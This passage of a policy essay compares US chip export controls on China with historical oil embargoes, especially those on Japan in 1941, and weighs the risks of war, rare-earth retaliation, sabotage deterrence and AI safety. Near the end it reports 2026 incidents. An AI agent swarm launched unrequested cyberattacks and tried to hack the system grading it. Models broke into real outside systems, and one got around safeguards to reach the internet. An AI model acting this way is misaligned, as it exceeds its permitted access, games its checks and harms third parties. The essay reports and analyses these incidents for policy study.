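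Huawei plans to start stacking layers of transistors in its AI chips in 2030, which would let it fit more transistors in each chip without EUV. Nvidia is expected to start stacking in 2028, with layers that are already denser than Huawei's.

Not every buyer needs the latest chip, however. Phones, many weapons and programs that run today's AI models need a certain level of performance, and once Chinese chips reach it, a better foreign chip is helpful but not essential. For these uses, China's position is closer to South Africa's. The phone chip that Ahmad and Wagner took apart performs about as well as the chips in the best Android phones of three years earlier, and Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year.

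## Retaliation and war

Spain responded to restrictions on its oil supply by bargaining. Japan also bargained, for about four months after it lost its American oil, but then attacked the United States and Britain and went on to seize the Dutch East Indies. People who warn that chip controls could start a war usually have Japan in mind, so it matters how the cut-off happened and how much it contributed to the attack.

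### American restrictions on Japan, 1939–41

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, relying largely on American oil. A 1911 commercial treaty hindered American trade restrictions, so in July 1939 the United States gave notice that it would end it. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) dates the American sanctions from January 1940, when the United States withdrew from the treaty.

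In December 1939 the State Department asked American companies to stop giving Japan plants, designs or technical information for making aviation gasoline. In *Keeping Friends Close and Enemies Closer*, Lehmann (2009) treats this as one of the most damaging measures. Because Germany had already stopped supplying Japan when war broke out in Europe, the American request left Japan without the foreign help it needed to refine good fuel or make it from coal, and kept it dependent on imports. The American limits on chipmaking machines have a similar purpose.

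In July 1940 Congress let the president restrict exports of goods that the United States needed for its own defence. The treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, wanted to stop all oil shipments to Japan and have Britain destroy the wells in the Dutch East Indies. Sumner Welles, who was then running the State Department, objected that this could drive Japan into war with Britain. President Roosevelt settled for restricting aviation gasoline of 87 octane or higher, along with some iron, steel and lubricants.

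The American limit on gasoline exports protected the supply of 100-octane fuel for US military aircraft but let Japan buy anything up to 86 octane. *From the 1941 US Freeze of Japanese Assets to a De Facto Embargo* (Ahn 2024, title translated from Korean) reports that the US Treasury noticed Japan buying ordinary American gasoline at five times the 1939 rate between July 1940 and January 1941. Nvidia, as a seller, similarly designed the A800 and H800 to fall just under the 2022 chip limits.

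Japan joined an alliance with Germany and Italy in September 1940, and that month Roosevelt banned exports of scrap iron. He added iron ore and steel in December and copper in January 1941, when the United States was supplying 80% of Japan's copper. Oil exports continued, and in the eleven weeks to the end of May 1941 Japan took about 4.65 million barrels from the United States, more than in the previous eight months.

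American officials largely foresaw how Japan would respond to an oil cut-off. Two government studies in the spring of 1941 concluded that if Britain and the Dutch joined a cut-off, Japan would have enough oil for about two years of war and no option but to seize the Dutch East Indies. Record recounts that Joseph Grew, the ambassador in Tokyo, had warned in December 1939 that anyone hoping to defeat Japan with economic sanctions was ignoring Japanese psychology. Grew thought the Japanese were too used to hardship to give in.

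### Southern Indochina and the asset freeze

On 2 July 1941 Japan's leaders, meeting before the emperor, approved plans to take over bases in the south of French Indochina, now Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. Aircraft and ships based there could reach Malaya, Singapore and the Dutch oilfields. They accepted the risk that this policy would lead to war with Britain and the United States. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, so the US government knew roughly what Japan planned.

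Roosevelt's cabinet agreed on 18 July to respond by freezing Japanese assets in the United States. Japan would then need both an export licence for each cargo and a separate release of the dollars to pay for it. Roosevelt still opposed stopping the oil altogether. He told the cabinet that a full cutoff would lead Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies and that war could spread across the Pacific.

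Japanese troops were already moving when Roosevelt suggested that the powers treat Indochina as neutral ground, like Switzerland. Tokyo showed no interest, according to Prologue Magazine, published by the US National Archives. On 24 July Roosevelt told the cabinet that he wanted a noose around Japan's neck that he could "jerk now and then", and that he didn't want to strangle the country yet. The freeze of Japanese assets took effect on 26 July, and Britain and the Netherlands imposed their own.

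### How the freeze became a full cut-off

The published rules still allowed Japan some oil. The United Press Association's *Embargo on Oil* reported at the time that an order of 1 August banned exports of motor and aviation fuel, and of the stocks from which refiners could make them, but allowed exports of other petroleum products up to their usual pre-war quantities. Yet Japan received almost no oil from the United States after the first days of August.

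The reason was the second permission, the release of Japanese money, which was up to a committee of three officials led by Dean Acheson of the State Department. On 29 July Acheson told the other two that Welles wanted them to take no action on Japanese applications for the next week. George Luthringer, a State Department economist, drew up a schedule under which trade would stop for two weeks and then resume, with Japan selling silk to pay for limited amounts of oil, but trade never resumed. By 16 August Japan had applied to buy $2.1 million worth of oil and had export licences for $180,000 of it, but the committee would not release the money even for the licensed oil.

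Historians have disagreed for decades about who intended the embargo. Irvine Anderson blamed a bureaucratic tangle that frustrated Roosevelt's wish to keep some oil moving. Jonathan Utley blamed Acheson, who wanted an embargo and used his control of the money to impose one. Record takes a view similar to Utley's.

Ahn argues that Roosevelt's officials stayed within his instructions. According to the Treasury's record of the 24 July cabinet meeting, Roosevelt refused to exempt oil from the freeze and explained that the policy could change from day to day without a new order. Welles added that an interdepartmental committee, almost certainly Acheson's, would make those decisions. On 31 July Welles told Roosevelt in writing that the committee was holding Japanese applications without acting on them. Lehmann also considers the embargo deliberate. He argues that an obscure procedure let the United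 States drain Japan's stocks while delaying the reaction that an open embargo would have caused.

These records make it hard to believe that Roosevelt knew nothing about the initial pause, but they don't prove that he meant a pause of a week or two to become permanent. On 28 August the Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura, complained to him and to Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, that no oil was arriving. Roosevelt replied that Japan could have oil within its quota, but neither he nor Hull did anything to make that happen. From then on Roosevelt was responsible for the embargo, whoever had started it. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, suggests that he was afraid of how the American public would react if he backed down.

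Officials may also have misread the lack of an immediate Japanese attack. *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs*, dated 31 July, argued that Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had made Japan less likely to respond to an oil embargo with a prompt attack on the Dutch East Indies. When two weeks passed without an attack and Tokyo asked for a summit meeting, the pressure must have seemed safe and effective. But a country needs months to prepare a war across an ocean, so two weeks without an attack were poor evidence that Japan would not go to war.

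American chip controls depend on licensing officials too. A rule that allows some sales can become a ban if nobody processes the applications, whatever the president intended.

### The failed talks

On 8 August Japan proposed that its prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, meet Roosevelt. Roosevelt was about to see Winston Churchill, who later reported that the president planned to keep negotiating to gain about a month, while leaving the economic measures fully in force. Churchill wanted Britain and the United States to warn Japan that any further advance could mean war. Record maintains that Roosevelt never made that threat plainly, although Ahn reads Roosevelt's July remarks to Nomura as a warning that the United States would fight for the Dutch East Indies.

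In September the army and navy chiefs in Tokyo argued that if Japan was going to fight, it should do so soon. A paper for the 6 September meeting before the emperor predicted that any concession would lead the Americans to "demand more and more". Hideki Tojo, the war minister, replaced Konoe as prime minister in October. In early November the leadership decided that Japan would go to war in early December unless there was a settlement by the end of November.

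Japan asked the United States to restore trade, supply it with oil, help it obtain resources from the Dutch East Indies and stop interfering in China. In return, Japan offered to make no armed advance in Southeast Asia beyond Indochina. Nomura also suggested a temporary deal to return both sides to their positions before July. Japan would leave southern Indochina, and the United States would let oil shipments resume. The heads of the American army and navy liked this idea because they wanted more time to prepare.

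Instead, on 26 November, Washington asked Japan to withdraw all its forces from China and Indochina. The note didn't specify whether "China" included Manchuria, which Japan had held since 1931, and Japanese leaders assumed it did. Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, dates the final decision to 1 December. Six days later Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor, hoping to keep the American fleet from interfering for about six months while Japan conquered Southeast Asia.

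### How much the embargo explains

Record attributes the decision for war to Japanese pride and the threat of economic ruin. The combined freezes destroyed between half and three-quarters of Japan's foreign trade, and the United States would restore it only if Japan gave up most of its empire. Sagan, whom Record quotes, also rejects the idea that Japan's leaders were simply irrational. He describes a long, agonised debate between "two repugnant alternatives".

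Dale Copeland, another political scientist, emphasises leaders' expectations of future trade. He defends this theory in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, by McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), with an example. A country's economy is worth 100 without trade. Trade raises it to 110, but the country specialises and comes to rely on its suppliers, so a sudden cut-off would reduce it to 85, a loss of 25. Even if it recovered to 100 over five years, its rivals could have reached 120 or 130 by then. Copeland believes Japan's leaders thought they could survive the loss of oil but not a decline in their position relative to rivals.

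Copeland also claims, more controversially, that Roosevelt kept the sanctions in place knowing they would draw Japan south, because Japan would have used any restored oil to attack the Soviet Union. Lehmann considers a related argument and objects that Roosevelt waited to impose the freeze until Japan had already chosen to go south. That timing weakens the idea that the embargo turned Japan away from the Soviet Union, but it leaves open whether Roosevelt maintained the embargo partly to keep Japan from changing its mind.

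In ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, the historian Michael Barnhart explains that Japanese army officers studied Germany's defeat in the First World War and blamed it on dependence on imported materials. Japan was even more dependent, so the army set out to conquer the resources it lacked. But the war in China used up the stocks that were supposed to make Japan secure, and it antagonised the United States, which sold Japan most of them.

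Benjamin Fordham, reviewing Copeland's book in the roundtable, adds that assassinations and other pressures had helped produce a group of leaders willing to accept a war they would probably lose. Different leaders with the same oil supply might have decided differently.

Japan adopted its southern policy on 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze, so the embargo can't have created its ambitions. But the embargo did give Japan a deadline for choosing between its empire and peace with the United States. Japan could put off that choice while American oil kept arriving, but after August each month of waiting left it with worse options. Barnhart is more convincing on why the two countries collided, and Record and Copeland on why the war began that December.

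### When attacking now beats waiting

A preventive war is one that a country starts because it expects to be weaker later. A target has a reason to start one when attacking now is worth more to it than either accepting the sender's terms or waiting.

Suppose the target would gain 100 from victory and lose 20 from fighting, whatever the outcome. It has a 30% chance of winning now and a 10% chance later.

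value of war now = 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10

value of war later = 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10

The target does better by accepting terms worth 15, but if the sender offers only 5, it does better by fighting, even though it will probably lose. If the target waits, its threat to fight will no longer be credible, and the sender can offer whatever it likes.

That last point can also lead the target to reject a good offer. The target may suspect that once it has grown weaker, the sender will cut the terms from 15 to 5. If it thinks the chance of this is above one half, the offer is worth less than 10 and the target fights. Japanese leaders worried about this when they predicted that one concession would lead to another.

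Japan's odds in a war with the United States were falling. Its navy had about 70% of the American navy's tonnage in late 1941, and Japanese planners correctly projected that this would drop to 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. Japan built more than twice as many combat aircraft as the United States in 1941, but less than a quarter as many in 1944. Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, promised to "run wild for half a year, maybe a year" but would promise nothing after that. Japan planned to make the war so bloody that the Americans would settle.

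Acheson later recalled thinking that no rational Japanese could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. He considered whether Japan would win, but he also needed to consider what else it could do. According to Barnhart, officials throughout the State Department likewise thought Japan's economic weakness made war unthinkable.

An embargo can push a target towards war by making peace less valuable to it or by making its chances of winning fall faster. The country imposing the embargo can offset this by offering better terms, making those terms harder to withdraw, or raising the expected cost of an attack. Franco's Spain had little to gain by fighting the countries that rationed its oil, and it could accept their demands.

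### Would China attack Taiwan over chips?

Taiwan governs itself, but Beijing claims it and has never ruled out taking it by force. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there. If chip controls led to a war, Taiwan would be the most likely place.

Japan's odds were falling, but China's position around Taiwan has improved for two decades, and its shipyards build warships faster than American ones. China therefore gains by waiting. *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), a report from the think tank CSIS, describes 24 runs of a war game in which China invades the island. The invasion failed in most runs, with terrible losses on every side, so Beijing would have good reason to want better odds before trying it.

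Advanced AI could change this. If Chinese leaders believed that an American company was a year or two from a system that would give the United States military dominance, they would expect their chances in a war to fall sharply, much as Japan's admirals did. Supporters of compute denial want the United States to keep a large lead in these capabilities, so more successful controls might give China a stronger reason to act early.

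The controls have also left China far better off than the embargo left Japan. Japan lost most of its foreign trade and the fuel for its navy. China has lost access to the best chips and the machines for making them, but it still trades with the world and has been refusing many of the H200s it could have bought. Washington also has not asked China to give up territory, as it asked Japan to do.

An invader of Taiwan might gain less from its chip factories than Japan gained from the Dutch oil wells it captured. Japan knew how to run an oilfield and was shipping oil home within months. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories unable to operate, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. The factories need ASML's engineers and spare parts, Japanese chemicals and American software. Bloomberg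 reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could also disable the most advanced lithography machines remotely.

China might keep some older production lines running with its own engineers and whatever materials were in the warehouse. Taking apart a captured extreme ultraviolet machine could also teach it a good deal about how to build its own. But it probably couldn't keep making the chips that would have justified the attack.

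In the example above, suppose that working chip factories make up 40 of the prize of 100, and that the war ruins them. Victory is then worth 60, and attacking now is worth −2 (0.3 × 60 − 20), so any peace would be better.

That calculation leaves out the damage to the United States. Most American AI chips come from Taiwan, so a war that stopped production there would slow American AI too, whether or not China captured the island. If slowing its rival that way is worth 15 to China, attacking is worth 13 again. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who opposes limits on finished chips, has a similar worry. If the factories stopped, a China already cut off by the United States would lose much less than one that could still buy from TSMC, and might end up closer to its rival in AI.

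Others see a more direct danger. Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a government-backed think tank in Beijing, said in 2022 that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on it like those on Russia. Ray Dalio compared the chip controls to the measures against Japan. But Chen was discussing much broader sanctions than chip controls, and Dalio drew his analogy without examining the conditions under which it would hold.

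In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggest that Taiwan deter a Chinese invasion by threatening to destroy its own chip factories. This would remove chips as a reason to invade, but the threat is hard for Taiwan to make, and it would not address Beijing's political reasons for wanting the island. Those reasons date to 1949, decades before Taiwan made strategically important chips.

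A Thompson-style attack also looks less attractive if China's assumed losses are raised from 20 to a more realistic figure. China would risk a war between nuclear powers and the loss of most of its trade, and it would lose the many ordinary Taiwanese chips its factories still use. Present evidence suggests that the chip controls add somewhat to the risk of war over Taiwan, but much less than the oil embargo did in 1941. The danger would rise sharply if American AI companies seemed close to a decisive lead and Beijing believed that Washington would use it without offering any terms.

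China could also pressure Taiwan without landing troops. The island imports nearly all its fuel and stores only about two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates a large share of its electricity. A naval blockade would be an embargo on that fuel. Taiwan's gas reserves would last for one of the shortest periods in the record of oil embargoes, and its chip factories can't run without power.

### China's restrictions on minerals and AI technology

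So far China has answered export controls mostly with its own. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons.

Rare earths gave China much more leverage. These metals go into strong magnets for motors, missiles and hard drives, and China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. China restricted magnet exports in April 2025, and in May Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week because it had run short of them.

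A carmaker uses up magnets as it builds cars, so losing its supply hurts production within weeks, as losing oil would. The American controls take years to produce a large gap in compute, so if each side cut off the other, the United States would be harmed first.

The effect on American policy was visible by the summer. In late May Washington told the main suppliers of chip design software to stop selling to China. It lifted the ban in early July, as part of the same bargaining over magnets that covered the H20 licences. Nvidia's lobbying probably helped secure those licences, so rare earths were probably not the only reason for them.

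On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China retaliated again, announcing far wider rare-earth controls that would have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials, much as the Foreign Direct Product Rule covers chips made abroad with American tools. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year, so China had delayed a US export control that would have closed a real loophole.

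Restricting rare-earth exports weakens China's leverage over time, though, because it persuades customers to find other sources. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The German government had rescued Leuna's synthetic petrol in much the same way in 1933. New mines and refineries will take years, but China can't count on having this leverage through the 2030s.

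In October 2026 Beijing proposed new export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict running certain models overseas but not using them through a website or app, and it exempts technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse.

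China's controls look like a much weaker weapon than rare earths. American companies lead in most of the technologies they cover and can already study the best Chinese models, which their developers publish. The controls may do more to keep Chinese know-how and engineers' work at home. They would also give Beijing the legal means to withhold future models if Chinese developers pulled ahead or stopped publishing.

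### Hormuz, 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how two sides can retaliate when each controls something the other needs. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf that normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, including oil from Iran's neighbours. The United States responded with a naval blockade of Iran's trade, which could stop Iran from selling its own oil.

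The fighting came first, so this case is better evidence about deterrence than about whether embargoes cause wars. For decades Iran had threatened to close the strait, and everyone knew roughly what that would do to oil prices, yet the threat did not prevent the attack. Holding a chokepoint also does not protect a country from a rival that holds another.

Most of the oil passing through Hormuz goes to Asia, so the closure threatened countries that had no part in the war, as the Arab production cuts did in 1973. A Chinese ban on rare earths would likewise hit Japanese and European manufacturers, and a war over Taiwan would cut off nearly everyone's advanced chips. Bystanders may press both sides to settle, but the American and Chinese governments can't rely on that because they don't control how long bystanders will wait.

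The chip and rare-earth dispute has gone better so far because both governments could suspend their measures without losing a war or admitting defeat, and because licences are easier to restore than destroyed ports or sunken ships.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

A country that expects to fall behind in AI can try to damage its rival's project, a step between accepting its position and going to war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds a theory of deterrence on this option. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

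*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bids for overwhelming dominance through AI, its rivals can stop it. They might begin by spying on the project, then corrupt a training run through a cyberattack, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. Each government knows that the others can do this, so none makes the bid. The paper presents this as a situation that may already be forming rather than a call to attack anyone, and suggests ways to keep it stable.

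In the preventive-war example, sabotage would keep the target's odds from falling from 30% to 10%. If the target can count on being able to sabotage its rival later, it has less reason to fight now. It would also lose much less through sabotage than by invading Taiwan, at least if the rival doesn't retaliate.

Deterrence of this kind needs a line that both sides recognise. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the forbidden activity has to be clear and possible to monitor, and that the state making the threat must have the means and the will to carry it out. The line was fairly obvious with nuclear weapons, but a training run that leads to a decisive system may look from outside like one that leads to a better chatbot. If governments set the line too low, they will threaten sabotage over ordinary commercial work, and if they set it too high, they may notice the dangerous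 project only when it has finished.

It is also uncertain whether governments could sabotage a rival's AI development effectively. A huge training run in one place may be fairly easy to disrupt, but a developer can keep copies of its work and start again, so one attack might delay it by only weeks. Governments may also be too slow to develop the methods they need. And AI companies would have to keep their security strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing their models, yet weak enough for a foreign intelligence service to watch their progress and break in.

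Even a workable threat fails if the other side doesn't believe it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) borrows a worry from nuclear strategy, that there is always someone who hasn't got the message. It also expects any arrangement based on such threats to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers build dangerous systems in projects too small to find. Sabotage could also escalate, because a government may not accept a missile strike on its data centre as part of an agreed arrangement, or may blame its rival for an accidental failure.

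*Against racing to AGI* does not reject deterrence on these grounds, because an unrestrained race also risks escalation and a slower one would leave more time to solve technical problems. The comparison is fair, but it depends on deterrence slowing the race, and nobody has tested whether it would.

Compute denial makes mutual deterrence through threats to sabotage data centres harder to balance. The more the controls succeed, the more China has to gain from sabotaging American data centres and the less it has to lose if the Americans sabotage its own. Washington would have to threaten something else, such as Chinese trade or military targets, and a dispute over one training run could then become a much larger conflict.

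## Whether denying a rival compute makes AI development safer

Even if the chip controls slow China's AI developers without starting a war, AI development could still be just as dangerous. The safety argument for compute denial requires that compute limit what a developer can build, so that withholding it slows the rival. It also requires that the rival's delay give the leader time to spare, and that the leader spend that time on safety rather than on getting further ahead.

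Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is a prominent supporter of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly and argued that the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) recommends working with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors ran short of chips, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

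### Compute and dangerous capabilities

Models improve fairly predictably as developers add compute. Chinese models have recently been about four to ten months behind American ones on several measures. But Chatham House argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers now make many of their gains through more efficient algorithms and better ways of running models.

More efficient methods do little to help a rival catch up with a leader who can use them too, but they are a stronger objection to denying compute when the concern is safety. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if much better models exist, and better algorithms make it possible for a developer with few chips to build one. Sastry and colleagues, who think governing compute is useful, list this among its limits, along with specialised models that could be dangerous despite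 needing little compute. Denial can therefore delay a dangerous capability but is unlikely to prevent it permanently.

### How much time a lead buys

Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and both sides normally advance at the same speed. If the Americans stop, the Chinese catch up in eight months. If the Americans continue at half speed, the Chinese need 16 months:

time until the rival catches up = lead ÷ (1 − leader's speed as a share of the rival's)

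In those 16 months the Americans make eight months' worth of progress, so they have again delayed themselves by eight months. However gradually the leader slows down, its rival catches up once the total delay equals the lead.

Amodei believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for research on alignment (getting models to do what people intend). A delay that long would exceed the current American lead on most measures. Tighter controls could help, since China might fall about two years behind if it relied on Huawei's chips alone. China could also agree to slow down.

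The calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American developers slowed down. Chinese developers learn from American research and train their models on the answers of American ones, so they would probably slow down too.

Denying compute to China may not give an American company more time to slow down, because its closest competitor is often another American company. If Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI and eight months ahead of any Chinese developer, it can delay for only two months before losing first place. Extending its lead over Chinese developers to 20 months would not change that. The American companies could use the longer lead only by slowing down together, and Amodei acknowledges that some ways of coordinating are legally difficult and would need government support.

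Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the United States is supposed to lead in, how large the lead must be, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. If a few months' lead makes no decisive difference, American companies could safely lose some of it, and they would not need chip controls to slow down.

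### Whether American companies have used their lead to slow down

For most of the time since October 2022, American developers have had a lead over China and controls to protect it. They kept increasing their compute for frontier training about fivefold a year. Amodei writes that progress became drastically faster around the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

He argues that slowing down earlier would have made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have learned much from them about preventing such behaviour. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, what companies did in the early years is weak evidence of what they will do with a lead now.

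*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Some delays followed. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, until at least January. He called this a proactive step rather than a response to an incident.

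Both companies acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. But neither case is good evidence that the lead over China caused the delay. OpenAI was reacting to its own model. Anthropic's decision fits the safety argument better, because Amodei wants to slow down while preserving the American lead. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether he would have waited if a Chinese developer had been level with the company.

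Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. That is about 5–12% of a lead of four to ten months. Amodei describes the wait as experimental and a small first step.

Others doubt that a broader slowdown will happen. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could make one unlikely. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote this before they announced their delays, but a delay of a few months might not change his view.

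The White House has treated the American lead in AI as a reason not to slow down. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chatham House likewise says the chip controls are meant to give the United States more time to advance its own AI. A government that values the lead for its own sake has no reason to slow down for safety, however large the lead becomes.

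So far, American companies seem to have slowed down because their own models worried them. A lead over China may have made those decisions easier, but there is little evidence that a larger lead would make the companies more cautious unless a law or an agreement between them required caution.

It is also uncertain how much the extra time would achieve. Amodei thinks researchers can learn an enormous amount from current models. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

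### Where the 2026 incidents happened

One of Amodei's reasons for slowing down is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. A swarm of AI agents launched unrequested cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the system grading its work. The incident did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet.

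He adds that less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

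Keeping chips from China would not have prevented any of this, because the models belonged to leading American companies and no foreign government had stolen or misused them. If fear of China makes American companies rush their testing, such incidents could become more likely.

American companies have published accounts of several failures, but that doesn't mean Chinese developers are more careful. American companies have the most capable models, and a Chinese company might keep a similar failure secret. A Chinese developer that reaches the same capabilities months later could make the same mistakes.

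Delaying China could help here even if American companies don't slow down, because researchers would have longer to work out what went wrong and publish a remedy before the next developer needs it. Amodei also expects AI to be one of the best tools for defending against carelessly built AI, so a longer gap would give defenders more time to prepare. But Chinese developers would have to learn about the remedies and trust them enough to use them, which would be easier if the two countries were cooperating.

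### Fewer developers at the frontier

Each frontier developer is another place where a model could escape control, a thief could copy it or an employee could misuse it. If every developer has the same independent chance p of a serious accident in a year, the chance that at least one of n developers has an accident is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of an accident in a given year. With four American developers, the chance of at least one accident is 18.5%. Adding two Chinese developers raises it to 26.5%. Keeping the Chinese developers away from the frontier for a year would therefore reduce the risk by about 8 percentage points, even if the Americans became no more cautious.

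However, the benefit is easy to lose. If the four American developers became less careful and each developer's risk rose from 5% to 7.4%, the total risk would return to 26.5%. The same would happen if they used their lead to build more dangerous systems sooner. A chip shortage could also lead Chinese developers to cut back on safety testing, which requires compute.

Denying a rival compute could make stealing models more tempting. A stolen model saves the thief all the compute that went into training it, although the thief still needs chips to run it. If China can't train a frontier model but has enough chips to run one, American companies will need stronger security.

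Having fewer developers would also make the industry easier to govern. The leading American companies answer to one government, and their executives took only a day to endorse a slower pace. Anthropic has since begun giving outside evaluators access similar to what its employees have. A White House accord in September encouraged similar steps across the industry.

But the companies might not keep their promises. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

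Sastry and colleagues warn that controlling compute could also concentrate power. A world with very few frontier developers might have fewer accidents but also fewer ways to stop one of them, or the government behind it, from abusing its position. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that other states would feel threatened whether a rival lost control of a very powerful AI or kept control of it.

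### Terrorists and other small groups

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of sabotage to restrain rival great powers, but recommends that governments keep advanced chips away from terrorist groups and small pariah states, much as they control uranium.

The oil cases are a poor guide to whether denying compute would work against terrorists. Oil embargoes targeted governments that had whole economies to supply and could build synthetic fuel plants, find other sellers, make concessions or go to war. A terrorist group can't build a chip factory, and governments don't have to offer it any terms. The United States and China would also share an interest in stopping it, so China could help enforce the restrictions instead of being their target.

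Small amounts of smuggling matter much more when the aim is to deny chips to a terrorist group rather than a rival state. A state that gets 10% of the denied chips can still fall well behind, but a terrorist group doesn't have to keep up with anyone. If it needed 80 chips, that would be one in every 1,750 of the 140,000 that Grunewald and Fist estimate smugglers took into China in 2024.

A rival might not need to buy chips, because it could download an existing model and rent enough compute to run it. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability is also falling quickly. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore combines controls on chips with security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and safeguards that stop models from helping with attacks.

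The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, so slowing China's developers by denying them compute could delay the point at which terrorists get a dangerous model for free. But the controls also encourage China to make its own chips and eventually to export them. A tracking system that covered only American products would miss those chips. An international register of AI chips, one of the options that Sastry and colleagues discuss, would work much better if China took part.

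### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They discussed AI guardrails in May but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. A Fudan University commentary (2026) credited the May summit with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

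In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Trump as planning to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Less than a week after Bessent spoke, the Commerce Department released its rule on renting chips abroad, which the Treasury had helped to write.

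The rule did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day it took effect. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, even though China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures and its suspension of a ban on selling gallium and other minerals to the United States was about to expire (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). The two leaders also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

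These talks are evidence that chip controls do not prevent all cooperation on AI safety. But the two governments have agreed only to steps that require little sacrifice, such as sharing information. An agreement to limit training would require each to give up a possible advantage and trust the other to do the same. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), considers progress much easier on farm trade than on AI or semiconductor controls.

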